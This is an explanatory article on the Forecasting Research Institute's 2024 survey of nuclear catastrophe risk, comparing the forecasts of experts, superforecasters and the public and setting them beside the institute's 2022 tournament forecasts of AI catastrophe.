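# The Forecasting Research Institute's nuclear risk study and what it shows about AI catastrophe forecasts

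## What did the nuclear study ask, and what did it find?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) develops forecasting methods for use in policy. In 2024 it ran a survey with Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental organisation in Austria that works to lower the risk of nuclear weapons use. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* that the median (middle) answer was 5% among 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy, 10% among 401 members of the public, and 1% among 41 "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

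The study is relevant to debates over forecasts of AI catastrophe because it asked the same two kinds of forecaster, experts and superforecasters, about an older danger. Two years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 169 forecasters about a range of catastrophic risks, including AI and nuclear war, and the two groups disagreed widely about AI. Nuclear weapons have existed for eighty years, and a profession studies how a nuclear war might start. If the two groups also disagree about nuclear risk, the novelty of AI cannot be the only reason they disagree.

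### Forecasting by judgment

The study used judgmental forecasting, in which people examine a question, weigh what they know and state a probability. Epidemiologists and climate scientists can use computational models, but no model predicts well what a frightened head of government will do in a crisis. The evidence for trusting judgment comes largely from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015. Its best forecasters outperformed both subject experts and intelligence analysts. They and others who showed equivalent skill in later tests by the company Good Judgment Inc are called superforecasters.

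Williams and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the forecasters' record. Most of the evidence that some people forecast reliably better than chance covers horizons of one to six months. The longer-range studies mostly concern quantities with plenty of past data, such as GDP or defence spending. The nuclear question runs for about 21 years and concerns something that has never happened.

The rarity of nuclear use also makes forecasts of it hard to check. A forecaster is well calibrated if the things to which she gives a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty, and checking that takes many cases. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), accurate calibration for nuclear use would require many actual uses and near misses. A superforecaster's record is therefore good evidence that she handles probabilities carefully, but much weaker evidence that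 1% is nearer the truth than 5%. To try to check accuracy sooner, the researchers added questions that fall due in 2026 and 2030, and scored participants on how well they predicted the experts' median answers.

### How the researchers ran it

The researchers first interviewed fourteen people with long experience of nuclear policy, in countries including India, Pakistan, Russia, Japan and the United States. Each gave a rough probability of catastrophe and then said what would change it. The interviewers asked them, for example, to imagine that by 2030 their estimate had risen substantially, and to say what must have happened. The researchers were looking for cruxes, questions on which experts were likely to disagree and whose answers would shift someone's forecast. Two researchers took candidate cruxes from the transcripts, sorted them by topic and turned them into questions with precise conditions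 for a yes or a no.

Participants completed the first survey, on how a catastrophe might come about, between March and May 2024. Besides the main question, it covered 14 general topics and included further questions on particular rivalries. Each participant chose one of four rivalries to match their expertise (China and the USA, India and Pakistan, the Korean Peninsula, or Russia and NATO), and the researchers assigned a second at random. So many people chose Russia and NATO that the researchers soon removed it from the random draw. The second survey, between June and August, covered 23 policies that might reduce the risk. All participants answered questions on six general policies, and the other 17 were specific to particular rivalries.

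To qualify as experts, participants needed five years' work relevant to nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The researchers emailed 514 people, advertised through professional networks, and asked prospective participants to nominate two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would not. Of the 239 people who expressed interest, 171 qualified and 110 completed the first survey. All but one of those 110 also completed the second. Of the 55 superforecasters who expressed interest, 41 took part and 39 finished both surveys. The members of the public came from a pool that FRI had recruited through Facebook advertisements for earlier studies. They answered a shorter version and were paid $20 per survey.

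Experts and superforecasters received $250 for completing both surveys and $50 for each hour beyond the fifth, up to ten extra hours. They could also win prizes later for good written reasoning and for accuracy. Payments before the prizes averaged $525. Participants put considerable work into their forecasts. The median participant reported nine hours, with about 7.5 for the experts and 13 for the superforecasters, and together they wrote about 747,000 words of explanation.

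The makeup of the expert group matters more. Of the 110 experts, a quarter were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan. Five were born in Russia, three in South Korea and one in China, but none lived in Russia, China or North Korea at the time, and only one lived in South Korea. Williams and colleagues call this disappointing and think the English-only survey probably kept some people from taking part. Most of the experts worked in universities and think tanks, and few worked in governments or armed forces. The 5% estimate therefore largely reflects the views of civilian analysts looking at several of the main nuclear powers from outside. The group may also be somewhat self-selected, since specialists in this field have been wary of attaching probabilities to nuclear war, and those who refuse to do so would be unlikely to sign up.

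### The headline forecasts

The study's threshold for a "nuclear catastrophe", 10 million deaths, is nearly fifty times the combined death toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which was about 210,000 on the upper estimates that the researchers gave participants. One small weapon used on a battlefield would kill far fewer people. Several participants who gave low forecasts thought some use of nuclear weapons was quite possible, but that killing tens of millions would take a long exchange or deliberate attacks on big cities. The researchers chose the high threshold partly because they thought worst cases had received too little attention compared with preventing any use at all.

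Forecasts varied widely within each group. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, ran from 1% to 18.5% for the experts, from 0.15% to 2.3% for the superforecasters and from 1% to 35% for the public. A quarter of the experts were at or below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter put the chance of the catastrophe at nearly one in five or higher. The superforecasters were closer together in absolute terms, and at least three quarters of them were below the median expert. In relative terms, their spread was almost as wide as the experts', since the top of their range was about 15 times the bottom, compared with about 18 times for the experts.

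A probability over two decades is hard to compare with one over ten years or fifty, so it helps to convert it to a yearly rate. Suppose the risk is the same in every year, and call it *r*. The chance of getting through 21 years without a catastrophe is then (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself 21 times. If *P* is the probability over the whole period, this gives:

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/21)

- Experts: 1 − 0.95^(1/21) ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.24% a year (one in 410).
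- Superforecasters: 1 − 0.99^(1/21) ≈ 0.0005, or about 0.05% a year (one in 2,100).

Small yearly risks add up. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* illustrates this with a frequent flyer who has a 1-in-100 chance of a serious delay on any one flight and will probably have at least one over a hundred flights. If the yearly rates held constant for a century, the total risk would be about 22% by the experts' estimate and about 5% by the superforecasters'. Assuming a constant rate is a simplification, because many participants tied the danger to particular disputes that may escalate or ease well before 2045.

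The conversion also shows how much depends on the definition. In 2005 a survey for the US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security experts about a nuclear attack of any size within ten years, and their median was 20%, or 2.2% a year. That is nine times the rate of the 2024 experts, for a far less demanding event. (The ten years passed without an attack, which is what one would expect four times out of five if the 20% was right.)

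### Where the danger might come from

Participants also estimated which rivalry would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened, dividing 100% among five rivalries and an "other" category. Russia and NATO came out as the most likely cause, with a median of 25% among experts who had chosen that rivalry as a speciality and 20% among the other experts. The corresponding figures were 28% and 20% for the Korean Peninsula, 15% and 15% for India and Pakistan, and 15% and 10% for China and the USA. The fifth rivalry was Israel and Iran. Experts on Korea did seem to rate their own subject as more dangerous than other experts did, though there were only 15 of them. For the other three rivalries with figures given here, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

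The crux questions show what would change people's minds. For each event, participants gave the probability that it would happen before 2030, then their probability of catastrophe by 2045 if it did and if it did not. Dividing the "if it did" figure by the person's original forecast gives a relative risk. A relative risk of 2 means the event would double the forecast, and 1 means it would make no difference. The table gives the medians for the events that mattered most and for one that did not matter.

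| Event before 2030 | Experts: probability | Experts: relative risk | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–USA fighting* | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO member* | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| India–Pakistan fighting* | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
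| A non-state group acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Accidental nuclear detonation | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |

*More than 500 deaths in one calendar year.

How much an event matters to a forecast depends on both its probability and its multiplier, which is how many times higher the forecast would be if the event happened. Suppose a forecaster held the expert medians throughout. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 5% overall and 11.5% if China invaded Taiwan (5% × 2.3). She would also give an invasion before 2030 a 25% chance, so her forecast without an invasion would have to be about 2.8% for the total to be 5%. Learning that China would not invade before 2030 would therefore cut her forecast by more than two fifths. Fighting between Russia and the United States has a larger multiplier but only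 a 5% chance, so ruling it out would cut her forecast by about a ninth. This is only an illustration, because the medians need not match any actual expert's forecasts and the Taiwan multiplier is based on only 36 experts' answers.

The researchers asked how a participant's forecast would change if they knew the event was coming, so these multipliers don't measure how much the event itself would cause the risk to change. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, might raise a forecast partly because it would be a sign that relations among the great powers had already deteriorated badly. The experts' answers also varied widely. For fighting between Russia and the USA, the middle half of the experts gave multipliers from 1.5 to 11.8.

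Some participants gave inconsistent forecasts, with their "if it happens" and "if it does not" figures both above or both below their overall forecast, which has to lie between the two. The researchers corrected these answers where they could and dropped the rest, which made up fewer than 5% of the forecasts they analysed. They deleted all the conditional forecasts for 19 of the 110 experts but for only 2 of the 41 superforecasters.

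Many events that nuclear specialists argue about had a median relative risk of 1, meaning that they left the median forecast unchanged. These included summits between rivals, another North Korean test, submarines becoming easier to detect, and an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An accidental detonation also had a median relative risk of 1, but participants disagreed about its effect. Many would raise their forecasts, while roughly 15% would lower them because they thought such an accident might frighten governments into acting.

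### What might lower the risk

For the policy questions, the researchers changed the rule and asked participants to count only the policy's own effects, not what its adoption might reveal about the state of the world. Two of the six general policies did best with both groups.

The first is a crisis communications network, a secure, encrypted system that would let the leaders of all the nuclear-armed states reach one another, individually or as a group, even after damage to other infrastructure. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster by 15%. Supporters often cited the Cuban Missile Crisis. Doubters replied that some states already leave existing hotlines unanswered, and that better communication wouldn't remove the reasons for a war.

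The second is a round of failsafe reviews, in which every nuclear-armed state would examine its systems for ways that a false alarm, a technical fault or a human mistake could lead to a launch. Experts expected this to cut the risk by 20%, and superforecasters by 10%. The main objection was that accidents account for little of the danger, most of which comes from deliberate use.

The other four were a ban on nuclear tests, an end to the production of fissile material for weapons, the removal of the US president's sole authority to order a launch, and limits on high-risk AI in nuclear command systems. The median expert thought that all six together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would reduce it by 42%. The groups differed much less on this proportion than on the size of the risk itself. Because the superforecasters started from a lower estimate of the risk,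 their median absolute reduction was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 2 for the experts.

Open Nuclear Network's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the press release for the study, describes "six key policies that could reduce the risk by 50%". That figure is the median expert's opinion about a scenario that Williams and colleagues consider very unlikely, and nobody has measured such an effect. Experts gave the communications network and the failsafe reviews a 15% chance of adoption each, and superforecasters gave them 10% and 7%. The experts' figures rose to 25% and 30% on the assumption that a non-profit group had $500 million to spend on the cause.

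Williams and colleagues concede that their choice of policies leans towards the "dovish" side, with more proposals for restraining arsenals than for strengthening them, although some experts believe that stronger arsenals would prevent war by deterring it. The only exceptions they mention are proposals for Russia and the United States to give low-yield weapons a larger role. They also warn against using the results to judge which policy would provide the most safety per dollar. Much of the benefit of preventing nuclear war could come from avoiding wars that would kill far more than 10 million people, and the survey did not ask about those separately.

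## Why did nuclear experts put the risk five times higher than superforecasters did?

The two groups' forecasts may differ because they hold different theories about nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate) could fail at any moment should forecast a higher risk than someone who trusts it. Williams and colleagues could check this because they had asked participants to rank statements on several long-running disputes in the field.

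### Beliefs about deterrence and escalation

The experts leaned slightly towards the more worried view on deterrence, escalation and disarmament. A third of them chose the statement that deterrence is inherently fragile, compared with 24% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to think that any deliberate use of a nuclear weapon would very likely lead to an exchange (56% of experts, 44% of superforecasters) and to want to push for total disarmament now (40% of experts, 34% of superforecasters). None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only 41 superforecasters, the study could easily have missed a modest real difference.

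The beliefs also did little to predict the forecasts. Experts who thought deterrence fragile or escalation very likely gave somewhat higher forecasts of catastrophe, while superforecasters with the same beliefs gave lower ones, and neither pattern was statistically significant. (Williams and colleagues report this test for deterrence and escalation, but not for disarmament.)

That is surprising, because an earlier survey had found a strong link between this belief and forecasts of nuclear war. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, describes a 1997 survey in which 34 forecasters responded to almost the same statement about fragile deterrence. Those who agreed with it gave much higher chances of nuclear war, with a correlation of 0.55 for war within ten years and 0.77 for war within a hundred, where 0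 means no link and 1 a perfect one.

The 1997 question was about any use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which may explain some of the difference. Whether 10 million people die depends on whether deterrence fails, how many weapons are then used and where they land. People's probabilities can also conflict with their stated beliefs. At the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 workshops, participants stressed how hard it was to say how a crisis would escalate. Yet their probabilities implied that an all-out nuclear war would follow one particular route 70–75% of the time, and they disagreed about which route.

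### How the first weapon might go off

The groups differed more clearly about how nuclear weapons might come to be used. The researchers asked about three kinds of non-test detonation before 2030. In a deliberate detonation, a state attacks on the basis of accurate information. In an inadvertent one, a state wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches a counterattack. In an accidental one, safeguards fail and a weapon explodes without an order from leaders. The table gives each group's median probability for each kind of detonation, and a rough forecast of catastrophe by 2045 if that detonation happened. The rough forecast is the group's headline median multiplied by its median relative risk.

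| Detonation before 2030 | Experts: probability | Superforecasters: probability | Experts: catastrophe if it happens | Superforecasters: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1% | 0.5% | 20% (5% × 4) | 6.7% (1% × 6.7) |
| Inadvertent | 1.3% | 0.1% | 15% (5% × 3) | 3% (1% × 3) |
| Accidental | 1% | 0.05% | 5% (5% × 1) | 1% (1% × 1) |

The groups were closest on whether anyone would deliberately use a nuclear weapon, which experts thought twice as likely as superforecasters did. If that happened, the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe would narrow from fivefold to about threefold. So some of the disagreement is about the chance of deliberate use, but a good deal of it is about what would happen next.

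The groups disagreed far more about launches by mistake, which the median expert thought 13 times as likely as the median superforecaster did. Yet if both groups knew that such a launch was coming, both would triple their forecasts of the overall risk, so the gap would still be fivefold. They disagreed most about accidents, by a factor of 20, but this can't explain much of the overall gap. The median multiplier for accidents was 1 in both groups, meaning that knowing one would happen wouldn't change the typical forecast.

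Multiplying medians gives only a rough guide, because the expert with the median forecast of catastrophe may not be the one with the median multiplier. The multipliers are also capped, since someone who starts at 50% can at most double her forecast, while someone who starts at 1% can raise it a hundredfold. This cap may explain part of the narrowing after a deliberate detonation. The medians also don't show how high some forecasts were. A quarter of the experts put the chance of deliberate use before 2030 at 10% or more.

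Subject to those warnings, the figures also suggest that most of the gap comes from the years after 2030. Multiplying the experts' columns together gives a contribution of less than half a percentage point of their 5% from detonations before 2030. The rest would have to come from the following 15 years, for which participants gave no detonation forecasts.

### Quiet since 1945, or luck?

Participants' written explanations suggest that they started from different evidence. Many of those who put the risk below 1% began with the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They added that leaders are mostly rational and that 10 million deaths is a high threshold. Those above 10% tended to begin with the current rivalry between Russia and NATO, the collapse of arms control treaties, and leaders who talk more freely about using the bomb. The researchers sorted these explanations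 by the size of the forecast, without separating experts from superforecasters, so the explanations are only indirect evidence of why the two groups differed.

There is no agreed definition of a nuclear "close call", so the history can be read in more than one way. The researchers gave participants six lists of close calls. One had 20 incidents between 1956 and 1995, or one every two years. Another, by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, had only three cases between 1945 and 2017 in which someone very seriously considered using nuclear weapons, or one every 24 years.

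Participants turned such material into numbers in very different ways. One estimated one close call a year, assumed that one in about twenty years would end in catastrophe, and forecast 5%. Taken literally, one catastrophe in twenty years is a risk of 5% *a year*, or about 66% by 2045. Another participant arrived at 3.04%, half of it from the mental health of leaders. That half assumed up to 38 new leaders of nuclear states over two decades, a 4% chance that each would be depressed, and a 1% chance that this would lead to a launch.

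The absence of a nuclear catastrophe since 1945 is only weak evidence for the lower forecast. At the yearly rate implied by the experts' 5%, the chance of getting from 1945 to 2024 without a catastrophe was about 82%. At the superforecasters' rate, it was about 96%, which makes the actual record only 1.17 times as likely under their forecast as under the experts'. The groups must therefore disagree mostly about how dangerous the coming decades are, and the past cannot settle that.

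### Worried specialists and cautious forecasters

Another possible explanation is that people who fear nuclear war are more likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it, and then work among others who share the fear. Experts at advocacy organisations did tend to give higher forecasts, and those with government affiliations lower ones, but the numbers were small and the differences were not statistically significant. Years of experience made no significant difference to the forecasts.

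Two other results count against it. The experts gave a lower risk than the public, whose median was twice theirs. The experts also weren't more pessimistic than the superforecasters on every question. They thought Iran was slightly less likely to acquire nuclear weapons before 2030, and their median for any other new nuclear state was 1%, compared with the superforecasters' 5%.

The best argument for the superforecasters' estimate is that they ask how often something happens before they consider how it might happen. A specialist can describe many routes to nuclear war in detail, which tends to make each seem more likely than it is. Superforecasters also appear to use small numbers more carefully. Their medians for the three kinds of detonation were 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%, while the experts' were all close to 1%. Some experts may have written 1% to mean "very unlikely", without intending a probability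 ten times as high as 0.1%. The Carnegie Endowment found that probabilities do not come naturally to all specialists, many of whom have little quantitative training.

The strongest argument for the experts is that staying close to the base rate (the frequency of similar events in the past) may not work for nuclear risk. It works well on the questions that made superforecasters' reputations, because most of those ran for only a few months, and things usually stay the same over that time. But when an event has never happened, the same habit pulls a forecast towards zero however great the danger is. Tetlock and colleagues also ask whether top forecasters have adapted to ordinary ranges of outcomes and are more likely to misjudge extreme ones. Experts may also know things that a careful outsider would not learn in 13 hours, such as how a particular warning system has failed before.

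The evidence doesn't rule out either case. Different starting points and the superforecasters' much lower estimates of mistaken launches seem to explain the results better than a dispute over deterrence theory does.

### Predicting what the experts would say

In an early check called reciprocal scoring, the researchers tested how well participants could predict the experts' median forecasts for catastrophe and for five of the crux questions.

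Superforecasters predicted the experts' forecast of catastrophe more accurately than the experts did, although experts did better on the cruxes. Many superforecasters presumably knew that experts were more worried than they were and still kept their own lower estimates.

The third of experts who were worst at predicting their colleagues' forecast of catastrophe had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the best third. But on the crux questions, experts who predicted their colleagues well generally put the risk of catastrophe higher, so these results don't show that the most alarmed experts are the least reliable.

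Another, simpler explanation for the 25% is that people often assume others think as they do. An expert who assumes this and whose own forecast is 25% will guess far from a median of 5%, while one whose forecast is 2% will guess close to it, even if 25% is the better forecast. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people know a group's opinion, and the group may be wrong. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence that people who are good at this also forecast real events well, but they call it limited and say it may not extend to such long-range questions.

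### Who has been right so far?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the lower forecast has scored better on every resolved question about nuclear war. In the 1997 survey, whose 25-year forecasts resolved in 2022, the experts gave the lower forecasts. Eleven of the 34 participants were experts on nuclear proliferation, and on average they put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25. The others, well-educated generalists, averaged 13% and 18%.

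This looks like the reverse of the 2024 result, but the two may be compatible. The 1997 specialists did better than generalists, not than people with a proven forecasting record, and the 2024 experts were also less worried than the public. Perhaps specialists are calmer than most people and superforecasters calmer still. The 1997 numbers are crude in any case. Participants had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, with instructions to round down to zero if that was closer. By fifty years ahead the two groups had converged, at 29% and 30%. (Williams and colleagues list these as medians, but Tetlock and colleagues report them as means.)

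Tetlock and colleagues had more evidence on two other subjects, which they scored using forecasts from 1988 and 1997. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. On which countries would openly become nuclear powers, specialists averaged 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. The specialists' warnings were also more reliable. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. But on secession and border changes, specialists did no better (0.097, compared with 0.092 for non-specialists). Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are better understood than the causes of a shift in borders. If so, the outbreak of nuclear war seems closer to border changes, where expertise didn't help.

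They also show that the specialists' good score on nuclear war depends on no war having happened. Had one broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73 (lower is better), because the generalists had given it a higher probability. Nobody can tell from the absence of a war over those 25 years whether the risk was low or the world was lucky.

Security experts' estimates have varied too much between surveys to provide a single "expert view" to compare with the superforecasters'. The 2005 Lugar survey's median of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years was four times the 1997 specialists' estimate for a similar event over the same length of time. The attacks of September 2001 came between the two surveys, and fear of nuclear terrorism may explain part of the increase. In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century, a think tank, asked 50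 national security experts about a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War, which killed roughly 80 million people. Williams and colleagues give the median as 5% over 25 years in their text but as 6.8% by 2030 in a table. If the 5% figure is right, these experts' estimate per year was close to that of the 2024 experts, even though the event they were asked about was about eight times as deadly.

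The Carnegie Endowment's pilot brought forecasters and specialists together in person for three one-day workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 participants in total. Each workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, all beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would reach each of a series of thresholds, from 100 further deaths, through a nuclear alert and nuclear use in the region, up to a nuclear strike on a US state.

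The Carnegie Endowment found no relationship between people's area of expertise and how likely they thought escalation was. Forecasters and specialists might therefore agree about how likely a crisis is to escalate, and disagree mainly about how often crises will begin. But the estimates varied so much that a fivefold gap between the groups could have gone unnoticed. In one of the China crises, participants' probabilities of an all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

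### What the coming years could settle

The 2024 study included five questions due to resolve in 2026. They covered the number of nuclear warheads in the world and in particular countries, deaths during 2025 in the war in Ukraine and in other conflicts involving nuclear states, and how many countries had signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Good scores on these would show that someone follows the subject closely, but would be weak evidence of who is right about catastrophe, since none of the questions concerns the use of a nuclear weapon.

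The cruxes that resolve in 2030 are a better test. For example, experts gave fighting between India and Pakistan a 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 6.5%. If it happens, the result favours the experts by about 3 to 1 (20/6.5). If it doesn't, the result favours the superforecasters by about 1.17 to 1 (93.5/80), as much as the whole period from 1945 to 2024 does. Experts also gave the higher probability on each of the six other questions about wars or invasions. If none of the seven events happened, the combined result would favour the superforecasters by roughly 1.5 to 1, or by less if one accounts for calm in one region often coinciding with calm in another.

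Peace until 2045 would settle much less. Someone who gives a 1% chance of catastrophe gives peace a 99% chance, and someone at 5% gives it 95%:

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04

If no catastrophe happened, that would therefore favour the superforecasters' figure by 1.04 to 1. A reader who first thought the two forecasts equally credible would then be 51% confident in the lower one. A catastrophe would favour the experts' figure by 5 to 1.

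### Can one number describe the risk?

Some critics would say that comparing 5% with 1% is misguided. Tetlock and colleagues cite the writers Nassim Taleb and Mark Blyth among those who called long-range geopolitical forecasting impossible. On this view, rare and extreme events depend on small accidents that nobody can foresee, and a precise figure offers false reassurance. A single probability also leaves out the size of the disaster. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance of a war that kills 20 million people, and another gives a 1% chance of a war that kills a billion. The first forecast implies an average of one million deaths, and the second implies ten million.

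Tetlock and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that deaths from a future world war might follow a pattern in which the worst cases are many times worse than anything before, and they want a scoring rule that reflects the danger of missing such an event. The Brier score would penalize a forecaster who said 1% before a catastrophe only slightly more than one who said 5% (0.98 versus 0.90). A logarithmic score, which takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would penalize the first forecaster much more heavily than the second (4.6 versus 3.0).

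They think forecasters' records have some value even over long periods. Giving those records no weight, they argue, would require certainty that the future has broken completely with the past, and people who are that certain tend to forecast badly. Using words instead of numbers can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30% but described it to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good.

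The Carnegie Endowment also wants nuclear forecasting to continue, despite the very wide spread in its own results, but it asks forecasters to state their uncertainty prominently and decision-makers to insist that they do. The simplest way to show that uncertainty is to report the range of individual estimates beside the consensus. For the 2024 study, that would mean giving each group's median with its interquartile range. The two groups' ranges overlap between 1% and 2.3%.

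## How does the disagreement over AI catastrophe compare?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change between June and October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. The experts' median was therefore between five and six times the superforecasters', which is close to the gap over nuclear weapons in 2024. But on nuclear catastrophe in the XPT, the experts' median was only twice the superforecasters'.

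### Four months of argument

The organisers designed the tournament to give participants repeated chances to change their minds. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. Finally, participants saw what other teams had forecast and why, and could revise once more. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers awarded prizes for good written arguments and for accuracy on questions due by 2030, and used reciprocal scoring for later dates.

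Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, especially on questions too distant for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. In support of the second possibility, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. Someone may sincerely think the danger will come only with much more capable systems, which could explain the difference between the short-run and long-run forecasts, but the overestimate of other people's worry is harder to excuse.

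### The gaps side by side

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table compares the tournament's final medians with the 2024 result, with the number of respondents in brackets. The AI medians come from Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the nuclear medians come from the institute.

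| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 (XPT) | 5% (30) | 0.73% (88) | 6.8 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 (XPT) | 12% (30) | 2.13% (88) | 5.6 |
| AI extinction by 2100 (XPT) | 3% (29) | 0.38% (88) | 7.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2050 (XPT) | 3.4% (13) | 1.83% (88) | 1.9 |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 (XPT) | 8% (13) | 4% (88) | 2 |
| Nuclear extinction by 2100 (XPT) | 0.55% (13) | 0.074% (88) | 7.4 |
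| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million by 2045 (2024 study) | 5% (110) | 1% (41) | 5 |

The groups even disagreed about which catastrophe was more likely. AI experts gave AI catastrophe a higher probability than nuclear experts gave nuclear catastrophe, while superforecasters thought nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as AI catastrophe.

For extinction, though, the ratio is almost as large for nuclear weapons as for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, than about the chance of war. Some participants thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

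The figures for nuclear experts come from only 13 people according to the institute's table, or 12 according to Williams and colleagues. With 13 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs roughly from the third-lowest answer to the third-highest. However, the tournament's 45 experts from other fields also had a median of 8% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100, so the twofold gap does not depend on those 13 alone.

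### Two nuclear forecasts that do not fit together

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, 80 times the 2024 threshold. Any nuclear war that met the tournament's definition would also meet the 2024 one, but a war that killed 50 million people would meet only the latter. A consistent forecaster must therefore give the 2024 catastrophe at least as high a probability as the tournament's over the same period, and probably a much higher one.

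The superforecasters' medians fail this test. In 2022 they gave 1.825% to the larger disaster by 2050, and in 2024 they gave 1% to the smaller one by 2045. The longer period explains part of the difference. Williams and colleagues convert the 2022 forecast to 0.063% a year, which corresponds to a period of about 29 years. At the same yearly rate, the risk over the 21 years of the 2024 question would be:

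1 − (1 − 0.01825)^(21/29) ≈ 1.3%

No consistent forecaster could give 1.3% to the death of 800 million people and only 1% to the death of 10 million. A consistent forecaster could hold both of the experts' medians, because the same conversion turns their 3.4% into about 2.5%, half the 5% that experts gave in 2024 to the death of 10 million. If the superforecasters' two answers had been in the same ratio, their 2024 median would have been about 2.7%.

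The most likely explanation is that different people answered in different circumstances. The tournament began less than four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its participants spent part of the time debating people who were more worried than they were, whereas the 2024 participants filled in a survey.

Medians of such small probabilities also shift when a few people are left out. To compare the tournament with a later survey, Hadshar recalculated the tournament's AI extinction medians using only the people who had answered both. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.38% to 0.225% when the group shrank from 88 to 78, and the AI experts' median fell from 3% to 2% when theirs shrank from 29 to 21.

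A ratio of 2 in one study and 5 in another is therefore weak evidence that the groups' disagreement about nuclear weapons grew. The same instability makes the match between the 2024 nuclear gap and the 2022 AI gap less impressive than it looks. The tournament allows a fairer comparison because the same superforecasters answered questions about both AI and nuclear weapons, at the same time and with the same threshold. There, the gap between the groups on catastrophe was much wider for AI than for nuclear weapons.

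### Do experts worry more about everything?

People who become experts on catastrophes may be more worried than others whatever the danger. If so, the disagreement over AI would have more to do with who becomes an expert than with AI. The nuclear forecasts give this idea some support, because experts on other subjects were as worried about nuclear catastrophe as the nuclear experts were, even though specialist knowledge should matter most in the specialist's own field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also reports that forecasts of different risks were highly correlated, so people who gave a high figure for one danger tended to give high figures for the others.

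Clancy uses this kind of evidence in his study of engineered pandemics. He puts the chance that the superforecasters are right and the biology experts wrong at about three in four, partly because people who give high probabilities of catastrophe seem to have a pessimism bias. Expertise in viruses is little help in judging AI or nuclear war, so if a biologist gives high forecasts for all three, general pessimism may explain them better than her expertise does. Clancy accepts that experts may know of routes to disaster that outsiders have missed, but he points out that the superforecasters had heard the experts' arguments before making their final forecasts.

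His other two reasons are weaker. One is that participants who predicted other people's forecasts better tended to give lower risks. The effect looks large for AI. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts on this measure had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts, but the top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters also scored better because they predicted one another well, which may only show that they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

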